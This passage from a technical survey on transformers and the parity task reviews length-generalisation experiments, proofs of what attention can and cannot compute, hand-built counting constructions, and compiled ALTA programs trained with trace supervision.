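These arguments do not rule out a transformer that learns to count somewhat further than its training examples. Chang and Bisk (2024) tested this in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*. They trained small transformers on rows of identical symbols to output, at each position, how many symbols had appeared so far. Training covered counts up to 50, and the test covered 51 to 100.

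Two trivial causes of failure had to be excluded. A model that has never seen position 70 may fail because of the position, so Chang and Bisk numbered the positions from a random starting point. A model that has never had to write "70" may also fail, so each sequence began with a random number from which to count on. All the number words up to 100 then appeared in training, but never more than 50 symbols in a row. Every model was perfect on the trained range. On the unseen counts, the best of five runs gave these accuracies:

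| Position code | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| Fixed sine waves | 4% | 79% | 49% |
| Learned absolute | 51% | 28% | 52% |
| Rotary (relative) | 38% | 93% | 99% |
| Single number | 9% | 58% | 84% |

The four-layer rotary model was the exception. Its median run still reached 97%, while the medians of the other four-layer models were between 27% and 39%. But it failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training ones. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs scored 100% with a single layer.

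A variant of the task separates new counts from new lengths. The sequences mixed ten symbols, and at each position the model had to output how often that position's symbol had occurred so far. Test sequences were up to twice as long as those in training, but no symbol occurred more than ten times in either. Four-layer transformers reached 100% accuracy with no position code, with sinusoidal codes and with learned absolute codes. The models thus handled longer inputs as long as the counts were familiar, as a table of counts would.

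Chang and Bisk also had models output the count modulo 10, and those with sine-wave or learned absolute position codes generalised perfectly from 50 to 100. This result may not carry over to parity. In a row of identical symbols, the count is the distance from the start, and the models appear to have obtained it from the position codes. In a bit string, zeros separate the ones, so a bit's position does not determine how many ones came before it.

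Later work has mostly found the same weakness. Yehudai and colleagues report that small transformers trained to count in short contexts fail in longer ones. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models also cannot count quantities unseen in training, and attributes this to a poor match between the models' visual and verbal parts.

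A large language model may give a wrong answer even when it has counted correctly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers could recover the count from a model's internal activations even though the model wrote a different number. According to Shaffy and colleagues, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found that language models accumulate counts across their layers and become less precise as the counts grow. Splitting the input into smaller parts and counting each separately restored the accuracy. The same method could be used for parity, since the parities of the parts can be combined.

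## Hand-built transformers that count and are correct at every length

A transformer with more than one layer can compute parity by comparing the number of ones with the positions in the string, which alternate between odd and even. A longer string can contain more ones, but it also has more positions to compare them with, so the transformer doesn't need an MLP that keeps alternating between odd and even for ever larger counts. Researchers have hand-built several transformers this way, each using the same weights at every length. Hahn had already proved two limits on what such a network can do.

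### What attention cannot do with a single bit

The first limit is Hahn's proof that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity on long strings. The proof removes the layers one at a time. If a few input bits are fixed to the values that score highest with many heads at once, those heads attend to the fixed bits and almost nothing else. Each vector after the first layer then depends on only a limited number of free bits, so a simple rule at each position can replace that layer. The same argument applies to the next layer. Once all the layers are removed, the output depends on a limited number of free bits, which is too few to compute parity on a long string.

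The argument does not apply to every function that depends on all the bits. A hard-attention head can check whether a string is all ones by attending to a zero if there is one, because a single zero determines the answer. Parity, by contrast, cannot be determined until every bit is known.

Softmax attention can use all the bits, but on a long string it cannot give any one of them much weight. Suppose that all of a head's scores lie between $-A$ and $A$. The weight on any one of $n$ positions is then at most

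$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \leq \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

With $A = 2$, this is about 5.5% for 1,001 positions and 0.055% for 100,001. Changing one bit can completely change the vector at its own position, but it changes the vector at every other position only by order $1/n$. Hahn proves this remains true after any fixed number of layers, because the MLPs can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor. The proof assumes the position codes are bounded, which keeps the scores bounded. A recurrent network has no such limit. If it stores the running parity, flipping an early bit flips the stored value however many bits follow.

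As strings get longer, the network's outputs for two strings that differ in one bit, and so have opposite parity, therefore become almost identical. Its probabilities approach 50%, and its cross-entropy, the usual training loss, approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for a network that always answers 50%. A network with such poor cross-entropy can still classify every string correctly, for example if it gives every odd string a probability of 0.5001 of being odd and every even string 0.4999.

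### A two-layer transformer that marks the right position

Chiang and Cholak built a network of this kind with two layers, two heads per layer and nine numbers in each vector. A classification token called CLS comes before the string, at position 0, and the network gives its answer there. In the formulas, $n$ includes CLS, so a five-bit string has $n = 6$ and its bits are at positions 1 to 5. Each position $i$ has two position codes, $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, which is $+1$ at even positions and $-1$ at odd ones.

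1. **Counting.** One head in the first layer attends equally to all positions. It averages the ones to get $k/n$ and the CLS marker to get $1/n$, and every position receives both numbers.

2. **Marking.** The MLP at each position tests whether the position's index equals the number of ones. It has three hidden units, which it combines as

$$m_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\Big].$$

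At $i = k$, the terms in the brackets are 0, 0 and 1. At all earlier positions they cancel; at $i = k-1$, for example, they are 0, $-2$ and 2. At later positions all three are 0. Therefore only position $k$ gets a mark, of size $1/n$.

3. **Testing for odd or even.** In the second layer, two heads at CLS look for the mark. One gives odd positions a score of $c$ and even positions $-c$, where $c$ is any positive constant, and the other does the reverse. The network subtracts what the second head finds from what the first head finds. The result is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

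For even $n$, the final number is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh(c)}{n^2},$$

and the network answers "odd" if $s$ is positive. For odd $n$, there is one more even position than odd positions, which makes the formula more complicated but does not change the sign. This imbalance is one reason for marking a single position. With unequal attention weights, the alternating terms in Rumelhart and colleagues' network would no longer cancel.

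For the string 01101, the first layer computes $k/n = 3/6$ and $1/n = 1/6$. The MLP marks position 3 with 1/6, whether or not the third bit is a 1. With $c = 1$, the first head gives position 3 a weight of 0.294 and the second gives it 0.040, so $s = (0.294 - 0.040)/6 \approx 0.042$. This is positive, which correctly indicates an odd number of ones. A string with no ones is also classified correctly, because the mark falls on CLS at position 0, which is even.

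The alternation between odd and even is in this network's position codes, which act as a table with one entry for each possible count, so the MLP doesn't compute whether $k$ is odd. The table always has an entry for the count, since a string never has more ones than bits.

### Perfect accuracy and vanishing confidence

Chiang and Cholak also implemented the network and tested it on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits. Its accuracy was perfect, but its cross-entropy approached 1 bit as the strings got longer. Both results follow from the formula for $s$, because the sign of $s$ is correct at every length but its magnitude shrinks as $1/n^2$. The output layer converts $s$ into a probability with a sigmoid, which maps 0 to 1/2. The probability of "odd" is 51.1% for 01101 and 50.00004% for an odd string with $n = 1{,}000$. A larger $c$ hardly helps, since $\tanh(c)$ never exceeds 1.

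The tiny margin would not matter in exact arithmetic, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the probability eventually becomes indistinguishable from 1/2 as strings get longer. With $c = 1$, the probability for an odd string would round to exactly 1/2 beyond about 3,600 bits, although $s$ would still be large enough to store.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak store every value together with its negative, which makes the mean zero, so the normalisation only rescales. This doesn't change any decision, because their MLPs have no bias terms and their outputs scale in proportion to their inputs. An added layer then removes everything except $s$ and $-s$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, normalisation turns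 these into two numbers of fixed size, with the same signs as before, whether $s$ was 0.04 or a millionth. Multiplying them by a large enough constant in the output layer brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired at every length.

This does not contradict Hahn's bound, which assumes that each operation can magnify small differences only by a limited factor. Dividing by an arbitrarily small standard deviation has no such limit. But transformer software always sets $\varepsilon$ above zero. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, one normalisation can magnify a difference by at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316. In the tests, a positive $\varepsilon$ lowered the cross-entropy, which still approached 1 bit on long strings.

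### Training does not find this solution

Chiang and Cholak then tried to train a transformer to compute parity. It had the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as the hand-built network, with somewhat wider vectors of 16 numbers. The network could therefore represent a solution, but training did not produce one, even when they tried many other settings.

To see why, they started from the exact solution (with layer normalisation and $\varepsilon = 0$) and varied only the weight that computes $k/n$. When this weight has its correct value, 1, the accuracy is perfect and the cross-entropy is 0. On either side of that value, the cross-entropy rises and falls so rapidly that gradient descent would have difficulty returning to the solution even after a small change.

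The marking step accounts for the oscillation. If the weight is $1 + \delta$ instead of 1, the target position becomes $(1+\delta)k$. When this falls between two positions, the MLP marks both and gives the nearer one the larger mark. One of the two is odd and the other even, so the nearer one determines the answer. The answer becomes wrong once the error $\delta k$ exceeds half a position, which requires $\delta$ above 1% for 50 ones and above 0.1% for 500. As the error grows further, the nearest position alternates between odd and even, so the answer alternates between right and wrong. Hahn and Rofin later traced this fragility to the high sensitivity of parity.

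The small influence of each bit also causes trouble on a much easier task, returning the first bit of a string. Transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of length 10 were hardly better than chance at length 1,000, because the other positions diluted the attention on the first. Multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$ made accuracy at length 1,000 perfect for every training length they tried. The same change cannot increase each bit's influence on $k/n$. The head that computes $k/n$ attends equally to all positions because its scores are all zero, and they remain zero after the multiplication.

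### Position codes that do not depend on the length

The code $i/n$ is unusual because every position's code changes with the length of the input. The third position has the code 3/6 in a string of five bits and 3/11 in a string of ten. Most language models could not use this code, because they have a causal mask, under which most positions have no information about how long the input will be. A causal mask would also prevent CLS, at the front of the string, from attending to any bits.

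Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed the dependence on length with a third layer. They let a transformer compute any function $f(n)$ of the length from position codes that depend only on $i$. The code at position 1 is $f(1)$, and at later positions it is

$$p(i) = i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1).$$

The terms of the sum $p(1) + \dots + p(n)$ cancel to leave $n f(n)$, so a head that attends equally to all $n$ positions returns the average, $f(n)$. If $f(n) = 1/n$, the code is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, the same values the START token supplies in Sum + Modulo.

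Their first layer uses this method to compute $\ln n$. The second layer counts the ones. It gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha = 1/100$, so all the zeros together weigh less than a hundredth of a single 1. The weighted average of the bits is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha/k - \alpha/n}.$$

This encodes the count through $1/k$ instead of $k/n$. Each position $i$ can therefore estimate what $\gamma$ would be if the count were $i$, using a code based on $1/i$, which does not involve the length. It then computes a score that is highest when the estimate is closest to the actual $\gamma$. Kozachinskiy and Steifer prove that the estimate is accurate enough that position $k$ always has the highest score. Positions start at 1 here, so a string of zeros has no position $k$, and the network checks for that case separately.

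The third layer multiplies the scores by a large number that depends on $n$. This makes the softmax concentrate on position $k$, whose code $(-1)^k$ gives the answer. The result is within 1/3 of $+1$ for an even count and of $-1$ for an odd count. Hahn's bound does not apply because the position codes, and therefore the scores, can grow without limit.

However, the proof does not give a size for the multiplier. Some multiplier is large enough for each length, because each length has only finitely many strings, but the position codes may have to grow extremely fast. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for writing algorithms directly into transformer weights, warns against unrestricted dependence on length, because a construction could in principle use it to decide problems that no computer program can decide.

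### Hard attention that splits ties

According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, Yang and colleagues also have a two-layer construction for parity. It uses a causal mask and needs no position codes, only a special token at the start, but it requires hard attention and layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$. Hahn's impossibility result does not rule this out, because that result concerns heads that attend to only one position even when several are tied for the highest score. Heads that share their weight equally among the tied positions can still average over the whole string and count.

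The layer-norm hash, a technique from the *Cookbook*, shows why $\varepsilon = 0$ is so useful for counting. A head under a causal mask typically computes $k/i$ and $1/i$ at position $i$, and a ReLU MLP cannot divide one by the other to get $k$. But layer normalisation of the vector $(k/i,\ 1/i,\ -k/i,\ -1/i)$ removes the common factor $1/i$ and gives the same result as for $(k,\ 1,\ -k,\ -1)$. Two positions with the same $k$ therefore get identical vectors, even if their indices differ. A head can look up position $k$ by comparing these vectors and attending to the best match.

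This comparison is far less reliable with softmax attention. The dot product of the vectors for 100 and 100 is 4, and for 100 and 101 it is only about 0.00000002 smaller. Hard attention still selects the right position, but softmax gives both positions practically the same weight unless something magnifies the difference.

### Four layers with ordinary softmax attention

Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed all of these assumptions at once. Their transformer has four layers, softmax attention and no layer normalisation. Its position codes depend only on the position $i$ and grow no faster than a power of $i$. It works with or without a causal mask because it does all its counting at the last position, which can attend to the whole string either way. That position's index equals the string length $n$, so its position code already contains $\ln n$.

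If we ignore the first layer for now, the network begins with the same weighting of ones and zeros as the three-layer construction and obtains $\gamma = 10/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho = \alpha(1/k - 1/n)$. In the final layer, position $k$ must again have the highest score, by a wide enough margin that the softmax gives the other positions negligible weight. For large counts, the differences between the positions' scores are tiny, so the network has to multiply them by something like $n^{10}$.

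This is difficult because only the last position knows the count. An attention score can multiply a number stored at the last position by a number stored at position $i$. Here the score needs a product of three numbers: $n^{10}$, a quantity that depends on the count, and $1/i$. The MLP can't multiply the first two in advance because a ReLU network only produces straight pieces. The layer in between uses attention to do so. It gives position $i$ a score of $\gamma \ln i$, which makes its weight proportional to $i^\gamma$, and averages the values $i^{10}$:

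$$\Gamma = \frac{\sum_i i^{\gamma} \cdot i^{10}}{\sum_i i^{\gamma}} \approx n^{10} \cdot \frac{\gamma + 1}{\gamma + 11}.$$

The approximation holds because $1^a + \dots + n^a$ is roughly $n^{a+1}/(a+1)$. So $\Gamma$ is a very large number multiplied by a function of the count. The final layer uses $\Gamma$ to give position $k$ a score higher than every other position's by at least a constant times $n^6$, and then reads the code $(-1)^k$.

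This only works if the string has at least one 1 and the ones make up no more than a certain fraction of it. The first layer therefore splits the string into $M$ strings, each as long as the original, where $M$ is a fixed even number. Each keeps the bits at every $M$-th position, has zeros elsewhere, and receives one extra 1. Every string then meets both conditions, and the extra ones do not affect the overall parity because $M$ is even. Separate heads process the $M$ strings in parallel, and the MLP combines their answers with a fixed number of units, since $M$ does not depend on the input length.

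Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that the network can be implemented at practical lengths because its position codes grow moderately. It still needs high precision. If the number of ones is proportional to the length, each score is a sum of terms of order $n^9$, while the margin for the right position is of order $n^6$. Ignoring constant factors, this requires accuracy of one part in a billion at 1,000 bits, whereas a 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about one part in ten million.

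### Why one layer is not enough

Chiang and Cholak's network proves that two layers are enough to compute parity if the position codes may depend on the input length. In 2025, Kozachinskiy and Steifer still listed the one-layer case as an open problem, even with such codes. One established way to prove that a single layer cannot compute a function is to divide the input bits between two people and work out how many bits they must exchange to find the answer. This method cannot rule out a single layer for parity, because one person only needs to send the other a single bit, the parity of their own share.

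Kozachinskiy and colleagues solved the problem with average sensitivity. In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Suppose the last bit is fixed. Each of the other bits then contributes one of two possible amounts to the weighted average, depending only on whether it is 0 or 1. Every number that a head returns is therefore a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits:

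$$\frac{a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_{n-1}x_{n-1}}{b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{n-1}x_{n-1}}.$$

The MLP and the output layer then perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications by constants and comparisons on these ratios. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the final answer can be expressed using polynomial inequalities in the bits. The coefficients change with the string's length, but the number of inequalities and the degree of the polynomials do not.

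Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes the sign of one of these polynomials (or makes it zero). Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that, for a polynomial of fixed degree, the average number of bits whose flipping changes the sign is at most about $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. Using a fixed number of polynomials raises this bound only by a constant factor. For parity, the average is $n$, since flipping any bit changes the answer, so a one-layer transformer must fail once the strings are long enough. The proof holds for any position codes, including those that depend on the length, and for numbers of unlimited precision.

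Sum + Modulo has only one layer, but it does not contradict the theorem, which applies to a single network of fixed size, because its MLP grows with the largest count. A larger MLP leads to more inequalities and so allows higher sensitivity. Hahn had made a similar point about his own results, that for any maximum length there is a transformer that is perfect on all shorter strings.

A second layer makes the larger MLP unnecessary. In Chiang and Cholak's network, the first layer sends the count to every position, each position makes the same small comparison, and the second layer collects the result. With one layer, only the MLP at the output position can use the count, so it must compute the whole alternation between odd and even.

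The table compares Sum + Modulo with the four constructions that have a fixed size.

| Transformer | Layers | Position codes | Attention and normalisation | Demands on size or precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum + Modulo | 1 | None, only START | Softmax | MLP grows with the largest count; neighbouring counts differ by about $1/k^2$ |
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Depend on $i$ and $n$ | Softmax; $\varepsilon = 0$ for high confidence | Output shrinks as $1/n^2$ without normalisation |
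| Yang and colleagues | 2 | None, only a start token | Hard attention; $\varepsilon = 0$ | Normalisation must magnify arbitrarily small differences |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Depend on $i$ only | Softmax; no normalisation; no causal mask | No known limit on the growth of the position codes |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Depend on $i$ only | Softmax; no normalisation; with or without causal mask | Position codes grow roughly as $i^{10}$ |

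## How far each algorithm generalises when only short examples constrain it

The hand-built and compiled networks are correct on long strings because somebody chose every weight. A trained network gets its weights from examples, and short examples may never use some parts of a correct algorithm. Shaw and colleagues worked out which parts of their three programs, Sequential (Relative), Sequential (Absolute) and Sum + Modulo, go unused on strings of up to 20 bits. They then trained networks on the programs' intermediate steps to see whether the networks failed where those parts were missing.

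### From program to weights

An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads, and a function that updates the variables at each position. An interpreter runs the program symbolically and can record every intermediate value. A compiler turns the same program into transformer weights.

It first assigns the variables to entries in the vector. A categorical variable, which has a fixed set of possible values, gets one entry for each value, while a numerical variable, such as the attention average in Sum + Modulo, gets a single entry that holds the number. In the sequential programs, one entry is 1 when the parity bit is 0, and another is 1 when the parity bit is 1. The done bit and the copies from the left neighbour are stored the same way. Embedding tables hold the starting values, with one row per token and, in programs that use absolute positions, one row per position. The attention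 weights only select positions and copy or average their values.

The compiler converts the update function into a list of rules, each of which changes one variable from an old value to a new one when certain conditions hold. It can derive the list by running the function on every combination of values. Each rule has its own hidden unit in the MLP. The unit's input is 1 when all the conditions hold, 0 when exactly one fails, and negative when more fail, and clipping then sets negative inputs to 0. The outgoing weights are $-1$ for the old value and $+1$ for the new one.

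The compiled versions of all three programs got every test string right.

### Minimal programs

A minimal program is what remains of a program after removing every part that the training examples never use. To find it, Shaw and colleagues run the program on all the training strings and delete every rule whose conditions never held. They also reset the starting values for any token or position that never occurred to a default. None of this requires training a network. With training strings of up to 20 bits, the procedure affects the three programs differently:

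- Sequential (Relative) loses nothing, since even three-bit strings use all seven of its rules.
- Sequential (Absolute) keeps its rules but loses the position labels after the 20th. All later positions then have the same default labels, so an attention head can no longer single out the left neighbour.
- Sum + Modulo loses the rules for counts above 20. Its parity bit starts at 0 and no remaining rule changes it, so the program answers "even" whenever a string has more than 20 ones.

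A program can have many rules and still generalise. The minimal ALTA program for adding two decimal numbers has 884 rules, yet examples with at most three digits are enough for it to add numbers of any length. Sum + Modulo needs only 31 rules for counts up to 20, but no finite training set covers the rules for every count.

In the earlier paper *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) suggested that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. RASP-L is a restricted language for transformer computations. If the shortest program is correct at every length, the network should be too. As Shaw and colleagues point out, Zhou and colleagues excluded the sum-and-modulo program for parity on intuitive grounds. Minimality gives a reason for excluding it.

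### Two theorems about the MLP

Shaw and colleagues connect minimality to training with two theorems. Let $\hat\theta$ be the compiled weights of the MLP, and let $z^1, z^2, \dots$ be the vectors that reach the MLP when the program runs on the training strings. The loss for any other set of weights $\theta = (W^1, b^1, W^2)$ is

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\left(\|W^1\|_1 + \|b^1\|_1 + \|W^2\|_1\right) + \sum_n \left\| f(\theta, z^n) - f(\hat\theta, z^n) \right\|_1,$$

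where $f$ is the output of the MLP and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. The first part is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights whose strength is $\alpha > 0$. The second part measures how far the MLP's outputs are from the program's.

The theorems concern strict coordinate-wise local optima, which are points where a small change to any single weight increases the loss. By the first theorem, the compiled weights are such a point only if the rule set is minimal. For example, the hidden unit for the 21-ones rule is 0 on every training example, so reducing one of its outgoing weights from 1 to 0.9 changes no output on those examples and lowers the penalty by $0.1\alpha$. The regulariser therefore pushes this weight towards 0.

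According to the second theorem, the compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local optimum if the rule set is minimal and $\alpha < 1$. Minimality ensures that every rule has a training example in which all its conditions hold and another in which exactly one fails. If the hidden unit's bias falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the unit's value on the first example drops from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. If the bias rises by $\varepsilon$, its value on the second rises from 0 to $\varepsilon$. In both cases the error grows by at least $\varepsilon$, while the penalty falls by at most $\alpha\varepsilon$, which is smaller because $\alpha < 1$. Similar arguments cover the other weights.

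Changing one weight at a time is a weak test. For example, the function $x^2 + y^2 - 3xy$ increases from 0 when either variable alone moves away from 0, but decreases when both change by the same amount. The theorem does not rule out a similar decrease when several compiled weights change together. The proofs also cover only variables with a fixed set of values, so they do not apply directly to the numerical average that the attention head in Sum + Modulo returns.

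### Training the MLP on program traces

The experiments used trace supervision, which means training parts of a network to reproduce the intermediate values of a known program. The interpreter ran each program on the training strings and recorded every variable at every position before and after each MLP step. Shaw and colleagues then trained an MLP to turn each "before" vector into its "after" vector, and the compiler supplied the rest of the network, including the attention weights. In the Sum + Modulo runs, the MLP received the count as a category.

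The training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings up to 40. Both sets contained roughly equal numbers of examples for each number of ones, whereas in purely random strings the number of ones clusters around half the length. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the MLP more tolerant of numerical errors. This tolerance matters most for the sequential programs, which feed the MLP's output back into it about 40 times for a 40-bit string.

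| Program | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones | Undetermined by short strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (Relative) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Sequential (Absolute) | 100% | 52% | 51% | Labels of positions after the 20th |
| Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% | Parities of counts above 20 |

All three networks fitted the training lengths perfectly, and each then behaved like the minimal version of its program. In Sequential (Absolute), the running parity must pass through position 21 to reach any later position, so a failure there corrupts the result for every longer string, even one with few ones. The MLP's input vector includes the position labels, but no training vector contained a label beyond the 20th, so the weights for those labels had no training signal.

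In Sum + Modulo, the entry for "21 ones" was 0 in every training example, so training did not affect what the MLP does when that entry is 1. The model can still handle longer strings if their number of ones appeared in training. A 35-bit string with 8 ones produces the same attention average as a 15-bit string with 8 ones, and the MLP has learned the answer for that average.

A shortage of capacity cannot explain why Sequential (Absolute) and Sum + Modulo failed, because their MLPs were larger than the one for Sequential (Relative). They had four hidden layers of 4,096 units, against two layers of 128. The MLP for Sum + Modulo also trained for eight times as many steps. These different settings make the comparison less clean.

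### Where the 78% comes from

An accuracy of 78% on long strings might suggest that the Sum + Modulo network had partly learned to handle them. But it is also what results if the network is always right up to 20 ones and guesses above that. If a share $p$ of the long strings has at most 20 ones, the accuracy is

$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = 0.78,$$

which gives $p = 0.56$. This is a plausible share for a test set balanced by number of ones. If every count from 0 to 40 were equally common among the long strings, 21 of the 41 counts, or 51%, would be familiar. If the lengths from 21 to 40 were equally common, and so were all possible counts at each length, the share would be 69%.

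The 78% therefore depends heavily on the choice of test strings. About 90% of random strings with lengths spread evenly from 21 to 40 have at most 20 ones, so the same network would score about 95% on such a test set. Its accuracy on strings with more than 20 ones would still be at chance.

The two algorithms fail differently. Of the long strings, 56% have a familiar count of ones (at most 20). Sequential (Absolute)'s scores of 52% and 51% imply an accuracy of only about 53% on these strings, while Sum + Modulo gets them right.

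### Whether counting itself is the limit

ALTA rounds numbers to a fixed list of values, so its programs need a table to convert a count to a parity, and any table built from short strings ends at the largest count in them. The 50% score is therefore partly due to the lookup table. Shaw and colleagues describe the rounding as a current limitation of the framework. It is also why they did not test Chiang and Cholak's two-layer algorithm, which would need more rules in ALTA as the maximum length grows, even though the original network has a fixed size.

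No ReLU MLP of fixed size can keep alternating between odd and even, so the table is not just a peculiarity of ALTA. Zhu and Chiang study what fraction of a one-layer transformer's possible weights, within a bounded range, solves a task on every string of length $n$. For majority, in a model without position codes, the fraction shrinks roughly as $1/(n \log n)$. For parity, it is exactly zero once $n$ exceeds $h+1$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units in the MLP.

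Presenting the count differently does not help an ordinary MLP either. If each count is a category, a new count is a new input with untrained weights. If the count is a number, the MLP can extend what it has learned, but only in a straight line. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves this for ReLU networks of any depth and width, and concludes that neither ReLU nor tanh networks can extrapolate a periodic function, such as the alternation of odd and even. Huang and Li's sine networks did extrapolate from the same counts on which ReLU networks failed, so the difficulty lies in the step from count to parity.

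Chiang and Cholak's network instead takes the alternation from its position codes, but short examples would not determine precisely enough the weight that computes the proportion of ones. On strings with at most 20 ones, an error in this weight shows up only if it is above 2.5%, but the network needs an error below 1.25% to handle 40 ones. A network could therefore get every training string right and still fail on longer ones, even with no table entry missing.

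### What the compiler supplies

Trace supervision leaves Sequential (Relative) little to learn, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The compiler already provides the running-parity algorithm, attention heads that look one position to the left at any length, and a fixed place in the vector for each variable. The MLP only has to learn a response to 12 combinations of four bits (leaving aside the START token), and all 12 appear in training. Small errors could still have built up over 40 layers, but they did not. The result establishes that short strings are enough to determine the update rule when everything else is given, but not that a transformer would learn this algorithm from strings and answers alone.

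A model that had to learn more of the procedure generalised less well. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes trace supervision for judging universal claims, where the intermediate state is again a single bit, the claim's running truth value. A model trained on the state updates applied the rule to longer sequences than one trained on final answers, but its accuracy still collapsed at greater lengths. The paper argues that a finite set of traces never determines how a procedure should continue beyond them. In Sequential (Relative), the compiled attention already determined how to continue, which probably explains much of the difference.

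Trace supervision does not require compiled weights. Shaw and colleagues suggest requiring only that a simple classifier can read the program's variables from the network's vectors, without fixing how the network stores them. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach with a network that applies the same layers repeatedly. The training loss compares the internal state after each repetition with the matching step of a target algorithm. The network also converts its state back to discrete values each time, to prevent errors from accumulating on longer inputs.

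### A better solution that training does not reach

The second theorem guarantees that a good solution exists, but not that training will find it. It also describes a different problem from the experiments, which used deeper MLPs and a squared error. The close match between minimal programs and trained networks is therefore an empirical finding that the theorems make plausible.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) measured how far training can end up from a known solution. They trained a 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested it on strings of 21 to 40 bits. One of their training objectives was description length, roughly the bits needed to specify the weights plus the bits needed to specify the correct answers given the network's predictions. Their reference point was a compiled version of Sequential (Relative),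 modified to run from right to left.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the answers | Accuracy on 21–40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Answers only | not measured | 25 | 56% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks were perfect on the training strings. The compiled solution's description was about 3,000 times shorter than that of the solution trained from random weights, so the objective favoured the compiled solution, but the optimiser failed to find it. In a smaller test with a two-layer MLP, Shaw and colleagues identified one possible cause. Hand-set weights take only a few distinct values, so their description is short, whereas the trained weights formed a single broad cluster.

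## Which algorithm standard training finds

Standard training gives a transformer only bit strings and their parities, without specifying an algorithm. Researchers have mostly used a trained network's mistakes to infer which algorithm it learned, because the two algorithms fail on different strings. The sequential algorithm fails when a string is too long for the network's layers or position codes, and the sum-and-modulo algorithm fails when the number of ones did not appear in training.

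### Early comparisons with recurrent networks

The first tests compared architectures by string length alone. In the 2020 study of formal languages, LSTMs scored 100% and transformers did not. The networks had to list, at each position, the symbols that could legally come next. Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers did badly on this kind of task because the labels can hide the state of the underlying machine. That explanation fits parity poorly because the labels reveal the state at every position. In the language of strings with an even number of ones, a string may end exactly when its running parity is 0.

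In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues extended the comparison to many more tasks, grouped by the kind of memory each needs. They trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 500. Recurrent networks solved parity at the longer lengths, while transformers stayed close to chance.

Position codes were one suspected cause of poor accuracy on longer strings, since training on short strings leaves the codes for later positions untrained. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, therefore drew the position numbers for each string at random from a much larger range. This raised average accuracy across the tasks, but accuracy on parity remained close to chance.

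These benchmarks showed that recurrent networks learn a parity algorithm that works on longer strings and that transformers do not. They give little indication of what transformers learn instead, because nearly every long test string combined new positions with a new number of ones. A random 500-bit string has about 250 ones, while a 40-bit string has at most 40.

### Larger models and a fixed length

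Anil and colleagues first tested whether larger models would do better. They used four of Google's pretrained LaMDA language models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on random strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested it on strings of 3 to 40 bits. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. All four did well on the training lengths and failed on longer strings in much the same way.

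Longer random strings again contained more ones, so the experiment that removed this confound used strings of exactly 30 bits. Accuracy was 100% when the number of ones was within the training range of 10 to 20, and roughly at chance outside it.

This result is hard to reconcile with a working sequential algorithm, because a 30-bit string with 9 ones requires the same kinds of update as one with 10. Merging neighbouring blocks in pairs would also have generalised, because it never uses the total number of ones. Anil and colleagues conclude that the models count the ones and apply thresholds to the count.

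Their second task gives similar evidence. The model reads a short program in which each line assigns true or false to a variable, often using earlier variables, and must give the final value of one of them. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines did well on longer programs if the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer was no longer than in training. A model that worked out many variables in parallel would be affected mainly by the length of this chain, whereas one that executed the program line by line would be affected by the number of lines.

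### Eight transformers with different depths and position codes

Shaw and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on the same data as in their trace supervision experiments, with up to 20 bits in training and up to 40 in testing. They varied the number of layers, weight sharing and the type of position codes, all of which affect whether a network could learn the sequential program. They kept the other settings fixed, including 50,000 training steps, six attention heads per layer and 2,048 hidden units in each MLP. All eight networks were perfect on strings of up to 20 bits.

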